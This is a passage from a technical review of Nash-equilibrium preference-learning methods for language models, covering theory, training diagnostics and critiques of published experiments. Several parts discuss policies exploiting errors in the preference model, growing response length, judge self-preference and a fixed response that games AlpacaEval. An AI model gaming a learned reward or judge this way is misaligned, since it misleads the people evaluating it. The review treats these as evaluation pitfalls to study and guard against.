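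Hosseini and colleagues prove that the duality gap under people's true preferences is at most 3εC, provided the number of samples N is at least 4C log(2/ε). Here ε is the preference model's typical error on pairs of base-model responses, and C is one over the probability of the base model's rarest response. If that probability is 10% and ε is 0.01, the theorem requires 212 samples and guarantees a gap of at most 0.3. For free text, C is so large that the theorem gives no useful guarantee. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method can achieve a gap smaller than a constant multiple of εC.

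The method can't produce a good response that the base model almost never writes. But choosing from 64 samples also keeps the policy within log 64, or 4.2 nats, of the base model, which limits how far the policy can exploit errors in the preference model.

The computation must be repeated for every prompt. With N = 64, each prompt requires comparing 2,016 pairs. If sampling and comparing took one GPU-minute per prompt, 60,000 prompts would take as much computing time as a training run of 1,000 GPU-hours. The approach therefore suits models that are available only through an interface, or tasks with few prompts and high stakes.

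### Signs of trouble

**Oscillating win rates.** In their synthetic game, Tiapkin and colleagues saw exploitability rise and fall during training for every baseline, including online IPO. Exploitability takes too much computation to measure for a language model, but a developer can save checkpoints and compare the newest with several older ones. A policy that beats the previous checkpoint but clearly loses to an older one may be cycling. Smaller steps, larger batches or a stronger pull toward a slowly moving target can help. An earlier checkpoint may also be better than the last one. In a ten-epoch run by Zhou and colleagues, EGPO's two highest win rates against the reference came at epochs 5 and 8.

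**Drift from the reference.** The average of log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over sampled responses estimates the KL divergence, and training already computes these terms. At the regularized equilibrium, the divergence is at most 1/(2τ), or 62.5 nats at τ = 0.008. A policy above this bound has drifted further than the equilibrium policy, but even a smaller divergence can be too large for the preference model to be reliable. Tang and colleagues ran SPPO, which has no penalty for diverging from the reference, for nine iterations and got the best model at the third. They suspect that later iterations exploited errors in the preference model.

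**Longer responses.** Over three iterations of SPPO, average response length rose 29%, from 1,676 to 2,163. Penalties don't necessarily prevent this. Length rose 36% with the best combination of penalties that Tang and colleagues found for the same model. Strengthening the usual KL penalty made responses longer, while strengthening the reverse form, KL(π_ref ‖ π), made them shorter but also lowered the win rate. Longer answers may be better, so it is useful to test whether annotators still prefer the new policy when both responses are about the same length.

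**Order bias.** In self-play, both responses come from the same policy, so the first response should win half the time. A different rate in the raw verdicts reveals order bias without extra comparisons. If the bias added the same amount to every probability, it would cancel on average, as the baseline does. A bias that multiplies the odds of the policy's own response doesn't cancel. Training then favors responses that rarely lose over ones that often win, unless the developer randomizes the order or averages over both orders. If the first response's win rate changes during training, the developer should also repeat the calibration check on the policy's latest responses.

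## Checking a trained policy, and what experiments have found

A successful policy has low exploitability, which means that no rival beats it much more than half the time. In a small game, anyone who knows the win rates can calculate exploitability exactly. For a language model, a search for strong opponents gives only a lower bound on exploitability, so it can't show that exploitability is low.

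### Measuring exploitability

In the unpenalized game, the strongest opponent always gives the response with the highest win rate against the policy, so the calculation only needs that largest win rate. In the penalized game, substituting the best reply into the payoff gives

penalized exploitability(π) = τ log Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ) + τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) − 1/2.

In the three-answer game with a reference policy of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the reference has an exploitability of 0.075 without a penalty and 0.025 with τ = 0.1. The penalized figure is lower because the penalty reduces the opponent's payoff from giving C every time.

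For a language model, the sum runs over all possible texts. Averaging exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ) over responses sampled from the reference gives an estimate, but the best few responses dominate it. At τ = 0.008, raising a response's win rate by 10 percentage points multiplies its term by about 270,000. The estimate is also too low on average, because a sample usually misses rare, strong responses.

It is simpler to look for good opponents directly. An opponent that wins 58% of the time proves that the policy's exploitability is at least 0.08. There are three main sources:

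- **Existing policies**, such as earlier checkpoints or models trained by other methods. These cost little, but they may share the policy's weaknesses.
- **The best of n samples.** The opponent draws 64 responses from the reference, for example, and gives the one that the preference model rates most likely to beat the policy.
- **A newly trained opponent.** The developer freezes the policy and trains another model to beat it. This is the most thorough search, but it costs another training run, and a weak result may only mean that the opponent trained badly.

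The best-of-n opponent also tests whether training has reached the regularized equilibrium π_τ. The earlier bound on the penalty's bias implies that such an opponent can beat π_τ at most 1/2 + τ log n of the time, which is 53.3% for n = 64 and τ = 0.008. If this opponent wins 60% of comparisons against the trained policy under the training preference model, the policy has not yet reached the equilibrium.

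Annotators should then judge the same match. If the opponent wins under the preference model but not with annotators, it probably exploits an error in the preference model rather than a weakness in the policy that users would notice.

Distinguishing a 53% win rate from 50% by two standard errors takes about 1,100 comparisons. Picking the opponent with the highest observed win rate also biases that rate upward. With ten equally good opponents and 1,000 comparisons each, it will be about 2.4 points too high on average. A developer should therefore retest the chosen opponent on new comparisons.

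### Why beating the reference isn't enough

"Nash Learning from Human Feedback", the 2023 paper that introduced Nash-MD, reported the first language-model experiments on the game. The policies were trained to summarize Reddit posts, and all started from the same supervised model, which was also the reference. PaLM 2 Large, a much larger model, compared every pair of policies on 2,000 samples, so each win rate has a margin of error of at most 2.3 points. The table gives results for four of the 13 trained policies.

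| Policy | Win rate against the reference | Lowest win rate against any tested policy | Exploitability is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-trained | 99.0% | 40.2% | 0.098 |
| Self-play | 98.3% | 40.8% | 0.092 |
| Nash-MD-PG with mixing weight α = 0.125 | 98.2% | 53.0% | 0 |
| Trained only against the reference | 94.3% | 14.8% | 0.352 |

The reward-trained policy did best against the reference, but it lost to the Nash-MD-PG policy 59.8% of the time. Once several policies beat the reference almost every time, their win rates against it hardly differ. The zero in the table only means that no policy in this set beat Nash-MD-PG, and a new opponent might still beat it.

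PaLM 2's win rates contain a cycle among the reward-trained policy, the self-play policy and one of the averaged policies, but all three margins are within 1.2 points of a tie. Since one policy beat all the others, these results give no reason to mix policies.

The developers say they did not aim to show that one approach is superior. The game used a learned preference model that was slightly more accurate than the learned reward model used in reward training, which may explain part of the 59.8%. The winning policy also had the best result of the six mixing weights tried in the same comparison.

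In some later experiments, the policy with the slightly higher win rate against the reference lost the head-to-head comparison. Zhou and colleagues found that Nash-MD beat the reference 72.9% of the time and MPO 71.9%, but MPO won 52.7% of their direct comparisons. They call this non-transitive behavior, but the three policies don't form a cycle, since MPO beat Nash-MD and both beat the reference.

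The reversal may also be due to chance. The evaluation used 100 prompts with ten responses each. The standard error is at most 1.6 points if the ten results for a prompt are independent, but it could approach 5 points if they are strongly correlated.

### Oscillation in small games

In small games, researchers can test a policy directly by calculating its exploitability after every update. Tiapkin and colleagues ran online IPO, EGPO and Nash Prox on rock-paper-scissors with deterministic wins, a lopsided reference policy and τ = 0.01. Exploitability rose and fell during training for all three methods, even with exact gradients.

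In a synthetic game with a neural policy, Nash Prox reached the lowest average exploitability over 25 runs. The other methods oscillated, except Online DPO, which isn't designed to solve the game and diverged.

These results are consistent with the convergence theorems. EGPO's theorem gives a steadily shrinking bound on the KL distance from the equilibrium. Exploitability can rise while that distance falls, as it did in the first round of the moving-reference example. The theorem also doesn't cover neural policies or step sizes above its limit.

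Zhou and colleagues simulated games with ten responses and random preferences. Nash-MD-PG, which takes one gradient step instead of a full mirror-descent update, converged only under a strong penalty, even with exact gradients.

In language-model training, the choice of checkpoint can change the size of a method's lead. In Zhou and colleagues' ten-epoch run, MPO's win rate against the reference rose from 58.5% to 71.9% between epochs 6 and 7, then fell to 66.3% by epoch 10. MPO trailed Nash-MD by 1 point at their best checkpoints but by 6.6 points at the final ones.

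### Fixed opponents and fixed references

Training against a fixed opponent has given poor results, but the reason is less clear. "Nash Learning from Human Feedback" suggests that the policy trained only against the reference had overfitted to that opponent. An overfitted policy should score especially well against the reference under the training preference model. But this policy scored 0.933 on that objective, including the KL penalty, while the Nash-MD-PG policy scored 0.986 without training on it directly.

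The policy had therefore failed to optimize its own objective. One possible reason is that it soon beat the reference in nearly every comparison, so the results gave little information about which responses to favor. Self-play avoids this problem because the opponent improves along with the policy.

Wang and colleagues tested self-play on safety. They fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with MPO for three rounds, using a preference model of the same size. GPT-4o then compared the fine-tuned model's answers with those of the starting model.

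| Training | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPO, round 1 | 51.8% | 21.7% | 26.5% |
| MPO, round 2 | 69.9% | 10.8% | 19.3% |
| MPO, round 3 | 79.5% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Without self-play | 30.1% | 15.7% | 54.2% |

The run without self-play used the same number of prompts as the full method but scored 57%, compared with 85%, counting a tie as half a win. All but one of the percentages match whole-number counts out of 83, so the test probably had 83 questions. The standard error would then be at most 5.5 points, which is too small to explain the gap.

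Wang and colleagues conclude that self-play is necessary to prevent overfitting to the opponent. However, their implementation replaces the opponent and the reference together, so the run without self-play may also have kept the policy tied to its starting point. This alone could have limited its progress.

In a separate test, keeping the reference fixed throughout training gave worse results. Wang and colleagues take this as confirmation that a fixed reference leads only to the penalized equilibrium. But moving the reference repeatedly has much the same effect as weakening the penalty, so a fixed reference with a smaller τ would be a fairer comparison.

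Four rounds of MPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model raised its average on six general benchmarks from 33.16 to 33.95, though its multistep reasoning score fell from 42.3 to 40.9. These benchmarks have correct answers, so they can show whether training has damaged other abilities, but they don't measure exploitability.

### Comparing solvers on language models

Zhou and colleagues compared six methods on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They trained on safety prompts with τ = 0.1 and a limit of 64 tokens per response, then selected the two checkpoints of each method that did best against the reference. Each range covers the four matches between EGPO's two checkpoints and another method's two.

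| Method | Best win rate against the reference | EGPO's win rate against it |
|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 77.4% | — |
| Nash-MD | 72.9% | 53.3–56.0% |
| Mirror descent | 72.8% | 56.4–57.9% |
| MPO | 71.9% | 50.6–53.1% |
| Online IPO | 66.8% | 64.8–66.2% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 55.2% | 73.6–74.2% |

The comparison between EGPO and mirror descent is the most informative because both used the same loss, sampling settings and learning rate. They differed mainly in EGPO's trial step, so EGPO's 56–58% win rate is fairly direct evidence that this step helped. Online IPO and Nash-MD-PG sampled their training responses at a lower temperature, so their results also reflect that difference. MPO ran on separate code, and its narrow losses could be due to chance.

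Tiapkin and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model with each of the three methods, using about 80,200 prompts. All three runs started from the same supervised model and used the same 2-billion-parameter preference model. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model then judged the trained models' responses to new prompts. The table gives the row method's win rate, with 99.9% confidence intervals.

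| | Against the supervised model | Against online DPO | Against online IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 93.3% ± 1.1 | — | 52.8% ± 1.7 |
| Online IPO | 93.6% ± 1.1 | 47.2% ± 1.7 | — |
| Nash Prox | 94.3% ± 1.0 | 53.4% ± 1.7 | 56.3% ± 1.7 |

The judge compared each pair in both orders, and about 40% of its verdicts changed with the order. Tiapkin and colleagues left these pairs out. Counting them as ties would reduce Nash Prox's win rates to roughly 54% against online IPO and 52% against online DPO.

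The intervals are probably also too narrow. Their width implies about 13,000 usable judgments for each match between trained policies, but the validation set had only about 4,220 prompts. Each prompt must have supplied several judgments, which the interval formula treats as independent.

Tiapkin and colleagues also gave Nash Prox an advantage in tuning. They tried up to 27 combinations of settings for it and nine for each of the other methods, because it has an extra setting for how quickly the target policy moves. They also chose a weaker penalty for moving away from the supervised model for Nash Prox (τ = 0.001) than for the others (τ = 0.01), so some of its better results may come from freedom to move further from that model.

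Online DPO beat online IPO, although only online IPO is designed to find the equilibrium. Online DPO had diverged in the synthetic game, so performance in a small game with strong cycles is a poor guide to performance on ordinary prompts.

### Direct Nash Optimization

Rosset and colleagues introduced Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) in 2024. It combines the preference game with stronger supervision from another language model. Its theoretical version repeats the mirror-descent update for the unpenalized game.

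To carry this out with a neural network, DNO compares pairs of responses. Let w be the difference between two responses' win rates against π_t, and let d be the corresponding difference in log[π(y)/π_t(y)], divided by the step size η. DNO trains π to minimize

−σ(w) log σ(d) − σ(−w) log σ(−d).

The loss is smallest when d = w, which gives the mirror-descent update exactly. The guarantee applies to the average of all the policies, as in ordinary mirror descent.

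Rosset and colleagues also prove that each exact update produces a policy that beats the previous one at least half the time. But each checkpoint in a series can beat the one before while the policy spirals away from the equilibrium. In the earlier mirror-descent example, the step from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) gives a policy that beats the old one 50.7% of the time but lies further from the equilibrium.

The practical version differs considerably. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, re-implemented it from the published description. Each of their three iterations worked as follows:

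1. For each prompt, sample five responses from the current policy and add one answer from GPT-4o, the teacher.
2. Have GPT-4o score all six answers from 0 to 6 in a single query.
3. Pair each answer scoring at least 5 with answers scoring at least two points lower. When the policy's answer beats the teacher's, a one-point lead is enough.
4. Add a limited number of pairs from earlier iterations.
5. Train on these pairs for one epoch with the DPO loss, using the current policy as the reference.

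The practical version replaces win rates with rubric scores. If an answer's score doesn't depend on the other candidates, the payoff doesn't depend on the opponent, so the problem is no longer a game. The best policy would give the answer with the highest score, as in reward training. GPT-4o may have scored answers relative to one another, since it saw them side by side, but Tsai and colleagues couldn't tell whether it did.

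The loss has also changed. The original target, σ(w), can't exceed 0.73 because a difference between two win rates can't exceed 1. The DPO loss sets the target to 1, which pushes the two answers apart for as long as training continues. Rosset and colleagues justify this by rescaling the payoffs and keeping only pairs with a large score difference. But Tsai and colleagues didn't test how well a two-point gap on a rubric stands in for a measured gap in win rates.

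The practical method also returns the latest policy instead of the average. Its reference policy changes every iteration, so no penalty keeps the policy close to the original model. The guarantees for the theoretical version therefore don't apply.

### What the re-implementation found

Tsai and colleagues published their results in 2026 but ran the experiments in 2024. They measured progress on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 prompts, with GPT-4o as both the opponent and the judge. The length-controlled win rate uses a regression to estimate how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the opponent's.

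| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 31.7% | 35.5% | 2,237 |
| After iteration 1 | 39.0% | 43.0% | 3,281 |
| After iteration 2 | 41.6% | 44.7% | 3,626 |
| After iteration 3 | 45.3% | 48.3% | 3,786 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, without this training | 41.4% | 39.9% | 1,873 |

On the same test, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model improved from 6.8% to 18.4%, and its answers became more than five times as long. In the original work, Rosset and colleagues reached 33% with another 7-billion-parameter model, but they used a different judge, a different opponent, and about ten times as many prompts.

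Tsai and colleagues also tested versions of the method with parts removed or changed. They ran these tests in a separate configuration, so the full method's score differs from the one above.

| Variant for Llama 3.1 8B | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| One policy sample per prompt instead of five | 44.9% | 39.7% | 3,251 |
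| No teacher answers | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| Teacher's answer always counts as better | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that the teacher won | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
| No pairs from earlier iterations | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

Measured by length-controlled win rate, the teacher's answers matter more than self-play. With only one sample per prompt, there is no self-play because every training pair compares the policy's answer with the teacher's, yet the win rate is slightly higher than with the full method. Without the teacher's answers, the policy trains only on comparisons between its own answers, and the win rate falls by seven points.

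The variants' raw win rates don't support such a clear conclusion. They are within 3.2 points of the full method's, and the standard error of a difference between two independent evaluations is about 2.4 points. Most of the apparent effect therefore depends on the length adjustment, which nobody has validated for answers as long as the full method's. The last variant also started from a different checkpoint. Compared with a run from the same checkpoint that kept the old pairs, it scored 9.9 points lower on the length-controlled measure and 3.5 points lower on the raw one.

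Tsai and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the variation between training runs is unknown. Changing the learning rate alone moved win rates by 5 to 10 points, about as much as removing a component. Their versions of online DPO and SPPO performed worse than the untrained model, but they draw no conclusions about those methods because they did little tuning.

### Bias in the judge

In the main DNO experiments, GPT-4o wrote the teacher's answers, scored the training candidates, supplied the opposing answers in the evaluation and judged the results. Tsai and colleagues cite a study that measured how much a judge favors a model trained on the judge's own data. On that study's scale, the bias averaged about 24%, and it was 3–9% when the judge and the data source belonged to the same model family.

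These figures can't be subtracted from the DNO results, but they make a comparison with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model unreliable, because the smaller model had learned from GPT-4o's answers and the larger one had not gone through this training. Comparing two models trained with the same teacher is safer, since the judge's preference for familiar answers affects both.

The gains were smaller when other models replaced GPT-4o as the annotator. The smaller Llama model kept 62% of its length-controlled gain when Llama 3.1 70B scored the training answers, and the Mistral model kept 82% with Mistral Large. But GPT-4o was still the judge, so the lost gain could reflect either poorer annotation or less resemblance to GPT-4o. Tsai and colleagues also didn't record which model wrote the teacher's answers in these runs.

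Zhou and colleagues used the same preference model for training and evaluation. This is a valid test of how well a solver optimizes that model, but it can't detect a policy that exploits the model's errors. Tiapkin and colleagues used a separate judge, but they had already used that judge to choose each method's settings, based on the method's win rate against the supervised model.

Even worthless answers can score highly. According to Tsai and colleagues, earlier researchers reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 with a model that gave the same specially designed response to every prompt.

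A more reliable evaluation would use one set of prompts and one judge to choose settings, then new prompts and a judge from a different model family for the final test. The judge should compare each pair of responses in both orders, and conflicting verdicts should count as ties. Annotators should check at least a few hundred comparisons, including enough between responses of similar length to show whether the policy wins by writing more.

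### Isolating the equilibrium objective

The reported gains could come from sources other than the equilibrium objective. Most of the methods train on fresh responses from the current policy, and Tsai and colleagues cite work that identifies this sampling as the main advantage of online training. DNO also learns from a stronger model's answers. Nash-MD's advantage over reward training may come partly from a more accurate preference model.

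The experiment by Tiapkin and colleagues comes closest to separating these effects, because all three methods used fresh samples, the same starting model and the same preference model. Online DPO ranked between the two methods that aim for an equilibrium, so the choice of solver and settings made at least as much difference as the objective.

A direct test of whether a changing opponent matters would train two policies from the same checkpoint with the same preference model, sampling method and computing budget. One policy's payoff would be its win rate against its own current version, and the other's would be its win rate against a fixed set of responses, which is an ordinary score. Any difference in the results would then come from letting the opponent change. The two policies should also end at similar KL distances from the reference policy, and several runs of each would show how much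 the results vary by chance.

The test also needs prompts on which repeated human judgments show a cycle among the best responses, or a majority favorite that the score ranks too low. If one response beats all the others and also has the highest score, both objectives favor it, and even a perfect solver would show little advantage. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test cyclic preferences, although these are the main motivation for DNO.

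The largest policies trained in these experiments have 8 billion parameters. A larger model may produce good responses more often before training begins, so these methods would have less room to improve it. It may also be better at finding errors in the preference model, so evaluating it would depend even more on human judgments.
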